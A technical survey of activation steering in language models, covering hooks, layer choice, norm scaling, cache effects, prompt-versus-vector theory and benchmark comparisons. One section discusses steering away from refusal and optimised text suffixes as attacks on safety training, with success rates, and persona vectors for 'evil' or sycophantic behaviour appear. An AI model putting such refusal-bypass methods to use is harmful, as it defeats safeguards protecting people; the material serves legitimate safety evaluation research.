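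Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, makes a vector by editing text. One trained network describes an activation in words, and another turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in a single maths solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt about its work. In the description of the activation at each point, he replaced the prediction of doubt with a prediction that the derivation would continue. If R(e) is the activation rebuilt from description e, each point gives a difference R(edited e) − R(e), and v is the average of these differences after scaling each to unit length. Adding v at paragraph breaks cut the length of the model's answers to grade-school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Building the vector took only one solution, but training the two networks took about 900,000 text positions. Vitenko did not test whether ordinary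 hand-written sentences would work as well as the edited descriptions.

### The hook

In PyTorch, the library that runs most open models, the programmer attaches a hook to a layer, and whatever the hook returns replaces that layer's output.

```
v     = steering vector of length 1
alpha = steering strength

function steer(layer, input, output):
    for each position p in output:
        if p is a chosen position:
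            output[p] = output[p] + alpha * v
    return output

handle = model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(steer)
text   = model.generate(prompt)
handle.remove()
```

If the programmer leaves out the last line, the hook goes on steering every later request.

With a key-value cache, the token positions a hook can steer differ from call to call. The layer first runs on the whole prompt, a step called prefill, and outputs one row per prompt token. Each later call outputs a single row for the newest token, because the cache supplies the keys and values of earlier tokens. To steer only the prompt, the hook acts only on the first call. To steer the last prompt token, whose activation produces the first token of the answer, it changes only the final row of that call. To steer every generated token, it acts on all the later calls.

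### Which layer, and which positions

Turner and colleagues tried a wedding vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL. It worked even at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and grew weaker after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Vitenko steers later, about 70% of the way up the model, and Aparin and Gaintseva steer at 75%. An early layer may not yet represent the concept in the form that the vector captures, while a vector added at a late layer has few layers left to act on it. The best layer also depends on the model and the vector, so most researchers find it by trial and error.

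*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives some idea of what the layers above do with the vector. The experiment added a vector at its usual layer, then subtracted it at a higher one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had turned the vector into some other representation of the task, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The vector evidently has to remain in the residual stream until those late layers.

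Injecting a vector at more layers does not necessarily help. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added emotion vectors from the same kind of probe either to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B or only to layers 16 and 17, at strengths suited to each setup. Steering every layer produced the target emotion in 69.9% of answers, with a fluency of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering only the two layers produced it in 74.5%, with a fluency of 4.3.

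The choice of token positions also affects the results. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for different sets of positions and graded the responses from 0 to 2, both for how strongly they included the concept and overall. Steering every prompt token gave the highest concept score (1.58) but a low overall score (0.88), because the responses got worse in other ways. Steering the prompt and every generated token scored 1.27 for the concept and 0.93 overall. Steering just the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best overall score (1.16), with 1.33 for the concept. Vitenko instead steers at paragraph breaks, where the model either starts a check or moves on. These breaks make up only 3% to 5% of the tokens.

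### Adding, removing and rotating

Adding a steering vector can change both the length, or norm, of an activation and its direction. For example, the activation (3, 4, 0) has a norm of 5, and the steering vector (0, 0, 1) is at right angles to it. Adding 2.5 times the vector gives (3, 4, 2.5), which has a norm of 5.59 and points 27 degrees away from the original. Adding 10 times the vector gives (3, 4, 10), which has a norm of 11.18 and points 63 degrees away.

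The second result still contains the 3 and the 4, but the next block normalises its input. Scaled back to a norm of 5, the result becomes (1.34, 1.79, 4.47), which leaves those two components at 45% of their original size. The smaller addition would have left them at 89%. Strong steering therefore weakens what the activation already contained, even though it only adds a vector.

If the activation had been (30, 40, 0), with a norm of 50, adding 10 would have turned it by only 11 degrees and left the original components at 98%. Jones dealt with this by scaling the vector to the average norm at a layer, and Vitenko scales it to the norm of each activation:

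h′ = h + α‖h‖v.

With α = 0.5, both (3, 4, 0) and (30, 40, 0) turn by 27 degrees. To scale by the norm in the pseudocode, we replace `alpha * v` with `alpha * norm(output[p]) * v`. The correction matters more in some models than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary much more from text to text in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, and that the first token of a prompt has unusual norms in Llama and Qwen.

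Scaling makes the size of the change comparable across tokens, layers and models, but it doesn't guarantee the same effect on behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which results depended heavily on steering strength and a single fixed strength worked poorly for many inputs.

Another operation removes the vector's direction instead of adding to it. For a v of length 1,

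h′ = h − (h·v)v.

This turns (3, 4, 10) back into (3, 4, 0) and leaves (3, 4, 0) as it is. Removal doesn't require choosing a strength, but it can only take away what is present, so it cannot push an activation towards the opposite of a concept.

Rotation turns the activation towards v and keeps its norm. Let r be the norm of h, and let u be the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to v. Then

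h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²)u),

where γ is the cosine of the desired angle between the result and v. With γ = 0.7, the activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (2.14, 2.86, 3.5), which still has a norm of 5. Every token ends up at the same angle to v, wherever it started, whereas adding a fixed vector moves some tokens much further than others. *Angular Steering* (2025) contains a proof that, if the norm is held constant, addition and removal are both special cases of rotation. Addition can turn an activation by anything less than 180 degrees, and removal always leaves it at 90 degrees to v.

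Keeping the norm fixed makes sense if concepts are stored in an activation's direction and not in its length. Aparin and Gaintseva found evidence for this in seven models, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes did about as well when every activation had been scaled to the same length, and probes that received only the length did little better than guessing.

However, keeping the norm fixed worked poorly for strong steering. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probability to real text. With γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the steered concept by no more than about 2.5 points. They suggest that a longer activation can carry more information besides the concept. A simpler explanation is based on normalisation. The next block receives the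 same normalised input at either length, so it adds the same output to the residual stream, and this changes the direction of a longer activation less. Later layers would then overwrite less of the original content. Neither explanation is complete, because rescaling made hardly any difference when Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector instead of setting the angle for each token.

### What stays in the cache

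A steered token can influence the text after the hook is gone. Suppose a hook on layer 20 changes the activation at one position. Layers 21 and above compute their keys and values for that position from the changed activation, and the software stores them in the cache. Removing the hook doesn't alter these entries, so every later token still attends to them. The entries for layer 20 and below are unaffected because the model computed them before the hook ran.

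Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, isolated this effect by asking Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. The model usually answered 17. They raised the activation of a single MLP neuron in layer 29 at the last position before the answer, then removed the hook. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so this is steering on a very small scale. The model still wrote "1" first, so the text so far was the same with and without the edit, but it then wrote "5" instead of "7". The edit reduced the ratio of 7's probability to 5's for the second digit from 1.48 to 0.97.

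The text was unchanged and the hook was gone, so only the cache could have carried the difference. To confirm this, Huang and Liu swapped the cached keys and values for that one position, in layers 30 to 35, between the edited and unedited runs, and the answers swapped too. Swapping only layers 32 and 33 moved the balance between 7 and 5 by about 68% of the full effect. In those two layers, swapping only the values moved it by 54%, and swapping only the keys moved it by 14%. The edit therefore acted more through what the position contributed to later tokens than through how much attention it received.

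Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the model was already close to a tie. Of 199 edits they had measured, only the one on this prompt changed the most likely number. On another prompt, the influence persisted but the answer stayed at 17.

Vitenko measured the effect that steering has through the cache in ordinary use and found it very small. He ran 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in total, through the model again with and without the hook, keeping the text the same. For tokens immediately after a steered paragraph break, the hook changed the probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of them the probability with the hook was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability without it.

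Steering through the cache can have a much larger effect if the vector is trained for it. Bao and colleagues steered only the first two prompt tokens, so the change could reach the answer only through attention to those tokens' keys and values. On Qwen2.5-32B, this still scored 1.00 out of 2 for including the concept, compared with 1.27 for steering every token. They report that vectors made for steering every token can't simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the two kinds of vector work through different mechanisms and have different best directions.

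Steering also changes which tokens the model writes, and those tokens stay in the context. Zhu and Zhu found that a brief intervention at the start of a response could affect the format of the final answer, even after long reasoning. They leave open whether the effect persists through the altered internal state or the generated text. Vitenko's comparison held the text fixed, so it can't answer this question.

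If the hook acts on every token, each new token receives the vector directly and also attends to earlier tokens that have already received it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* gives this build-up as a reason why steering can become unstable. Its alternative, the one-time cache edit, uses differences of means computed from keys and values instead of activations:

K′ = K + cₖSₖ and V′ = V + cᵥSᵥ,

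where Sₖ and Sᵥ are the mean differences at each layer and cₖ and cᵥ are their strengths. Cached entries do not pass through any further layers, so an edit at one layer doesn't alter the stored entries of the layers above. Vitenko looked for signs of build-up in his own method and found none. Steering removed at least 99% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt, from the start of an answer to its fiftieth paragraph, and the text did not become more repetitive. He suggests that this is because he steers so few tokens.

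### Hooks on a production server

The pseudocode is written for one prompt from one user. Servers usually run models through an inference engine such as vLLM, an open-source library that processes many requests at once. This causes two problems for hooks.

On a live server, the rows a layer outputs belong to different requests, some still in prefill and others partway through an answer, and a simple hook would steer all of them. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for reading activations on live servers, notes that the software has to work out which request and token position each row belongs to. It also notes that the serving engines' official extension points give access only to the final logits.

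The other problem is speed. vLLM saves time by recording the graphics processor's operations as a CUDA graph and replaying it for each token. A replay does not call Python functions, so an ordinary PyTorch hook would never run. In vLLM Hook v1, released in November 2026, Ko and colleagues build the steering operation into the recorded graph by default and report only a small slowdown. PyTorch hooks remain available, but only in the slower "eager" mode, which runs each operation from Python. The operator writes a configuration file that specifies the steering method, strength, layers and vector location, and individual requests can override these settings.

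Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report that *EasySteer*, which is also built on vLLM, runs 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering frameworks. It includes ready-made vectors for eight application areas.

An engine that manages its own cache can also undo steering. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used PyTorch hooks on an earlier version of vLLM, which cut running times from several hours to tens of minutes. The paper warns that when vLLM recomputes part of the cache, it leaves out the steering, so the stored keys and values revert to their unsteered values. Steering can also carry over into an unsteered request if a server reuses the cached prompt from a steered one, because that cache contains the altered keys and values.

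## Can a prompt or a prefix do what a steering vector does?

Three papers reach different but compatible conclusions about whether prompts and steering vectors can replace each other, because they compare different things. Zhu and Zhu (2026) consider the output of one attention head, and prove that changing one token's activation can affect it exactly as an added prompt token would. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, consider exact activations, and prove that almost surely no text prompt produces the same activations as steering. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, considers the behaviour of the whole model, and finds text that changes it much as a steering vector does.

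### Making one token do the work of two

Turning a prompt into a change of activations is easy in principle. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that one can run the model on the same response with and without the added prompt and take the difference in activations as the prompt's effect. That difference varies with the layer, the token and the text, while a steering vector is usually the same for every input. Zhu and Zhu work out when a single vector is enough.

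They consider one attention head at one position, which we can call the reading token, and hold its activation and those of all earlier tokens fixed. Let the last token of the text have score a and value v, and let an added prompt token have score b and value w. Steering the last token has the same effect as adding the prompt token if it gives the last token

a score of a + b and a value of (av + bw) / (a + b).

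In the earlier single-head example, two content tokens had scores 3 and 1 and values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a token with score 4 and value (0, 2) made the output (0.375, 1.125). To get the same output by steering, we give the second content token a score of 5 and a value of (0, 1.8). The scores still total 8, and 3/8 of (1, 0) plus 5/8 of (0, 1.8) is again (0.375, 1.125).

The difficulty is that one vector has to change both the score and the value. Zhu and Zhu first move the last token's activation a fraction b/(a + b), here four fifths, of the way towards the prompt token's activation. This gives the right value, because values are a linear function of activations, but generally the wrong score. They then correct the score by adding a vector z that the value matrix maps to zero, which leaves the value unchanged.

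The theorem requires that such a z exists and that adding it changes the score for the current query. This is a mild requirement for a single head. In GPT-2-small, a head's value matrix maps 768 numbers to 64, so at least 704 dimensions of the input have no effect on the output. The condition fails only if none of these dimensions affects the score.

The resulting vector is right for only one reading token, because the next token will have a different query. In the example, (0, 1.8) is the right mixture only when the added token's score is four times the last token's. Suppose a later query gives the added token a score of 1 instead of 4 and leaves all other scores the same, including the steered token's 5. The prompted output is now (0.6, 0.6), but the steered output is still (0.375, 1.125).

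Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds when the query changes at right angles to both the difference between the two tokens' keys and the change that steering makes to the last token's key. A query of 64 numbers can therefore vary in at least 62 dimensions without breaking the match. If the query also moves outside those dimensions, the error is at most proportional to the distance it moves outside them, and it never exceeds the largest distance between any two of the original values.

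Longer prompts are harder to match. Each added token brings another key, so there is another direction in which the query must not change. Steering more tokens has a similar effect, because they all receive the same vector but have different keys. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B. As they added prompt tokens or steered more tokens, the number of harmless dimensions fell and the error tended to rise. These tests used the model's actual attention, including the normalisation and position encoding that the theorem leaves out.

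Stronger steering at one position can approximate steering at several. If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires about four times the strength used to steer both. The match is inexact because steering also changes the attention weights. On OLMo, the strength predicted this way gave the smallest average error of those tested.

None of this makes steering and prompting equivalent in a whole model. A layer has many heads, and the same vector must work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where a vector can match each head separately, but no single vector matches both. In other cases, the heads' errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs. Steering one layer also changes the activations that reach the next, but the theorem treats those activations as fixed.

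The theorem shows how steering can act like a prompt, but it is also unclear how closely practical steering vectors resemble the constructed ones. On 100 safety examples, Zhu and Zhu fitted a vector to match a prompt across all heads and compared it with a difference-of-means vector. They call the two highly correlated in the main text but only partially aligned in the appendix.

### Why no text prompt gives exactly the steered activation

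Mishra and colleagues first point out that a model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and context length are finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so almost every point in the continuous activation space corresponds to no prompt. A text prompt can reproduce a steered activation only if the steering vector moves one prompt's activation exactly onto another's.

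A vector drawn at random has zero probability of doing this, but real steering vectors are computed from the model, so the proof for them relies instead on the randomness of the model's initial weights. It builds on a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that two different prompts almost surely give different activations.

Mishra and colleagues compare the steered activation of one prompt with the ordinary activation of another. The squared distance between the two activations, g, is a function of the model's weights, and it is zero when the second prompt reproduces the steered activation. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, which means that near any point they equal their own Taylor series, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as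 a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single setting of the weights for which g is not zero rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one.

Randomly chosen initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that training doesn't change this, because a gradient-descent step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it to zero volume. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

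Mishra and colleagues prove the result for three kinds of vector:

- **Random vectors.** The steered activation at any position almost surely differs from every activation that a text prompt can produce.
- **Difference-of-means vectors.** The same holds if each set has at least two examples and the examples vary in length and wording. A single pair can fail. If we add the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at a strength of 1 to the activation for "Hate", we get exactly the activation for "Love".
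- **Adversarial vectors.** Someone could choose a vector specifically to make the steered activation match another prompt's at one position. Adding the same vector at the next position then almost surely breaks the match.

These theorems cover only adding a fixed vector at every position, and a hook can make other changes. For example, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes replacing a prompt's activation at one layer with the activation from a paraphrase. A text prompt can produce that replacement activation, because the paraphrase is itself a text prompt.

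The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. Rounding could in principle give two prompts the same activation, but this seems to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found no identical activations at the last token. They also found none after compressing the model weights to 8 or 4 bits.

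### Trying to recover a prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also introduced SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a text from its activations at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three models with up to about a billion parameters. They used ten prompts to test steering against the refusal direction and another ten to test a vector that gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead took the token with the closest activation at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. The model gave its unsteered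 answer to that prompt.

Failure at the first token reveals little about whether a longer prompt could bring the activations at the end of the question close to the steered ones, and those activations matter most for the answer. Nothing comes before the first token, so its activation can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and no prompt can shift it gradually. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original.

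In a further experiment, Mishra and colleagues removed the restriction on length and put 1 to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. They then compared the activations on the question and answer with the steered ones. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often behaved as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The distance did not shrink in the other two models either. Apparently the examples and the vector produced similar behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

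### Searching for text that comes close

Akar's algorithm, ActGCG, searches for a suffix to the user's question that brings the model's activations close to steered ones, without requiring an exact match. It compares the two sets of activations at the chat template's tokens between the question and the answer, which are the same for every question, and adds up the squared distances over those tokens and four layers. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for one token in the suffix and keeps the best candidate.

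The main test used a difference-of-means vector for answering in German. For each of 30 English questions, Akar searched separately for a 20-token suffix to imitate the vector. The suffixes produced German answers to 86.7% of the questions on Gemma-2-2B, 96.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma, adding the steering vector itself at the template tokens produced German answers to 90%, so the suffixes were nearly as effective.

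A user can simply ask for an answer in German, but the result is informative because the search used only the target activations. It included no German answer or instruction to write one, yet text that brought the model's activations closer to the target also changed the language of its answer. Suffixes trained to make the model begin with a fixed German sentence did worse, at 36.7% on Gemma and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, though Akar tried only one such sentence.

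One suffix can also serve many questions. Akar trained a shared suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones, where it produced German 73.3% of the time on Gemma and 96.7% on Llama. The Gemma figure rose to 96.7% when GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The rewriting did not significantly change the final distance from the target activations, so distance alone does not predict how well a suffix works.

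Akar also tested the reverse, turning suffixes into a steering vector. He measured how each of the 30 suffixes for Gemma changed the activations at the template tokens, then used the average change as the vector. At a strength of 2, it produced German answers 80% of the time. The average worked better than using each suffix's own change on its own question (63.3%), probably because averaging removed some of each suffix's peculiarities.

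### Soft prompts and deep prefixes

The theorem's counting argument does not apply to learned prefixes, because their vectors can take a continuous range of values. This does not guarantee that a learned prefix can match any given steering vector.

In Akar's soft-suffix experiment, 20 trainable vectors replaced the 20 text tokens, and gradient descent adjusted them towards the same target activations. The table gives the percentage of German answers at two strengths of the target steering vector.

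| Model and strength | Text suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, strength 1 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, strength 2 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 1 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 2 | 96.7 | 70.0 |

The soft suffix did much better at the lower strength, so the restriction to real tokens was limiting the search. At the higher strength, Qwen often gave an empty answer. Akar attributes this to an overly strong vector, which would make the target a poor one, so getting closer to it would not help. When Akar replaced each trained vector in the suffix with the nearest real token, the resulting text produced no German answers.

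Mishra and colleagues had less success with soft prompts. In a preliminary experiment, they trained 1 to 15 vectors placed before a question, and none reproduced the steered answer. This doesn't contradict Akar's result, because the target behaviour was different and the vectors came before the question instead of after it. Position also mattered in Akar's experiments. Text placed before the question produced German at most 66.7% of the time on Gemma. When the search also had to match steered activations on the question itself, the best result was 33.3%.

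The formula for a single head shows how a deep prefix could imitate a steering vector. A prefix that receives 1% of the attention and has a value of (0, 50) changes an output of (0.75, 0.25) to (0.7425, 0.7475), which is very nearly the same as adding (0, 0.5). But the prefix's share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer, while the steering vector is added at a fixed strength, so the imitation works well only on texts of similar length.

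### Different activations, same behaviour

The theorem of Mishra and colleagues would hold even if the steering strength were one millionth. The steered activation would almost surely match no text prompt exactly, yet the model would almost certainly write the same text as it would without steering. Exact equality is a stricter requirement than similar behaviour because a model maps a continuous range of activations to a finite number of tokens, so many different activations must lead to the same token.

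In one of their experiments, they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations on those words did not match the steered ones. Copying is a weak form of imitation, though, because the prompt already contained the answer.

Similar activations tend to give similar outputs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* derives an upper limit on how much the model's output probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning, and this limit depends mainly on the distance between their activations. This supports ActGCG's approach of searching for nearby activations. But the limit doesn't rule out two distant activations producing the same output, as they did in the copying experiment.

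Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer a possible explanation for why exact values matter so little. They passed closely spaced activations through several layers and measured where the layers moved neighbouring points closer together and where they spread them apart. Activations from real text sat in regions where the layers drew points together, which the researchers call basins, with zones of stretching between them. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, the layers at first changed their lengths differently from those of natural activations, but the difference shrank as the activations passed through more layers. So even if no prompt produces a particular steered activation, the model could still end up processing it much like one that a prompt does produce.

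The basins also corresponded to behaviour. When Llama 3 8B Instruct refused a harmful question, the activations of its answer lay in one basin, while those of an ordinary answer to a harmless question lay in another. When the researchers steered only the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most of the tokens that followed fell into that basin too. In this example, a prompt and a steering vector led to the same basin.

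Languages showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into separate basins, and moving an English activation into the Chinese basin generally made the model's next token Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues then chose a strength for each token that moved its activation to the lowest point of the Chinese basin. On general web text, 77.9% of the resulting tokens were Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but we would expect it if reaching the right basin matters more than moving a fixed distance.

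This evidence is limited. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory, and in some experiments they removed most of the context to isolate the feedforward layers. They illustrate the refusal comparison with only one question of each kind. The correction also can't fully erase the steering vector, because in the subtraction experiments described earlier, the vector's effect depended on it remaining until late layers.

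When researchers compare only behaviour, the answer varies with the task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Prompting probably does better at imitation because a prompt can name a person and so bring in everything the model knows about them, while a single vector cannot easily supply that much information. A prompt can therefore do some things that a steering vector cannot, even though the theorem about exact activations favours steering.

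### What steering reveals about typed attacks

Researchers often demonstrate weaknesses in safety training by steering a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. This shows that the model can still produce the unwanted answers and that anyone able to change its activations may obtain them. Mishra and colleagues rightly object to inferring from this that a user could obtain them by prompting alone.

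A good example is a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its activations. Across 572 harmful requests, a simple text-only attack never succeeded against this model, but steering succeeded 91% of the time. Against six other models, the text attack succeeded 77% to 99.7% of the time, and steering at least 98%. The scoring was lenient, as it counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Steering had a high success rate on all seven models, so its success could not distinguish the model that resisted the text attack from the other six.

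The theorem does not rule out typed attacks. The caption to the paper's opening figure states that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, but the proof covers only exact activations. An attacker can get a harmful answer without reproducing those activations. In the many-example experiment, the unwanted behaviour appeared even as the activations moved further from the steered ones, so searching near the steered activations could miss a prompt that works.

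Akar's results also blur the distinction between access to a model's weights and access to its text input. Finding a suffix requires the weights, but using it requires only text input, and a suffix found on one model may work on another. The readable German suffix developed on Gemma-2-2B worked for all 30 test questions on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Imitating a vector that suppresses refusal was much less successful, and the results transferred poorly to other models.

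Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report typed attacks and changes to activations separately. A company that offers only a chat interface needs to test typed attacks directly, including ones developed on other models. A company that releases its model's weights also has to assume that someone will attach a hook to change the activations.

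## How well does steering control behaviour, and what does it cost?

Increasing the steering strength usually produces more of the target behaviour but makes the answers worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that responses became steadily less relevant to the user's instruction as strength increased, whichever steering method they used. A measure of control therefore means little without a measure of answer quality, because one can nearly always get more control by accepting worse answers.

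Suppose one steering method makes 90% of a model's answers polite but cuts its exam accuracy from 60% to 40%, while another makes 80% polite and leaves accuracy at 58%. Neither is better on both measures. But if the second method, at a higher strength, also reaches 90% polite with accuracy at 50%, it is better than the first at that level of politeness. Researchers therefore test each method at many strengths and plot control against capability. A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

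The usual baseline for steering is a prompt, which anyone can write in a minute without training data or access to activations. Prompting can also improve from one model version to the next. Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors that raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. When they switched to the next version of the models, prompts worked much better, the vectors no longer beat them, and the project ended.

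### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench, the source of the scores quoted earlier for trained and averaged vectors, to compare many methods on equal terms. They took 500 concepts from the written labels of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues used these examples to make vectors at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

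The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the strength and the other half to test it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which was placed before the user's instruction.

A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

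3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and layer, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to activations, more flexible than one vector) | 0.741 |
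| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect the concept as well as steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of the responses steered with a difference of means scored zero on at least one of the three counts. Prompting's average also rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Larger models presumably follow instructions better, which makes prompting more effective but does little for steering with a vector.

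Probes and differences of means detected concepts in text equally well, but probes were less than half as good at steering. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had found the two methods nearly tied at steering emotions, so the ranking of methods depends on what they are used to steer.

Some of the low scores reflect the choice of vector more than steering itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels of sparse-autoencoder features are often shallow, which hurts any method that relies on them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features and came close to LoRA's score, but even LoRA was well behind prompting. AxBench also suits prompting unusually well, because every concept in it comes with a written description.

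### Learning from prompts

A prompt doesn't push equally on every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much a prompt changed the activations of a response, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength everywhere. Their Prompt Steering Replacement models set the strength from the activation itself:

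h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v.

If w·h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the first token receives 2αv and the second receives nothing. This is a simple closed loop, because the injection depends on a value computed as the model runs. Heyman and Vandeputte train v, w and b to bring the steered activations close to those produced by prompting, using only responses in which the prompt had worked. One version steers a single layer and another steers every layer.

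On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, the all-layer version scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The varying strength accounts for only part of this result, since a fixed vector at every layer, trained the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053. When only one layer of Gemma-2-9B was steered, fixed and varying strengths both scored 0.90.

Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. To compare methods, they adjusted each one's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scored how strongly the trait appeared on a scale up to 100.

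| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Formatting instructions were harder. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting satisfied 85.7% of them and the best replacement model 71.9%. This is partly because some instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, which a single vector per instruction type cannot encode. Without those types, the all-layer version beat prompting on three of four models. Combining a prompt and a vector worked better than either alone. Adding one-layer steering to the prompt raised accuracy on Gemma-2-9B to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence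 fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

*Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also models steering on prompting, but works on attention. Zhu and Zhu say its interventions follow the contributions a prompt makes through attention.

Steering's lead over prompting on AxBench depends on which harms one counts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and averaged eleven measures of harm to the model's other abilities and behaviour. Every activation steering method that produced more of the target concept than prompting also did more harm on average. On Gemma-2-2B, the all-layer replacement model raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48, both on scales from 0 to 2. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

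This average weights the eleven measures equally, so a user who cares about only a few of them could reach a different conclusion. A user who wants as much of the concept as possible may also accept the drawbacks of steering, since it produces the concept at a level that the prompt does not reach.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

The vectors that Bao and colleagues trained for just four prompt tokens are also like prompts in that they are not applied to the generated tokens. The table compares them with prompting and with vectors trained to steer every token. All the vectors were trained with a loss that compared a response containing the concept with one lacking it, which worked better than training only on responses containing the concept.

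| AxBench overall score | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector on every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector on a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The prompt-only vectors beat prompting on two of the three models and full steering on all three. The difference in lost capability, which Bao and colleagues measured by having the models solve school maths problems while steering them towards unrelated concepts, was much larger. These results are for vectors trained only on responses containing the concept.

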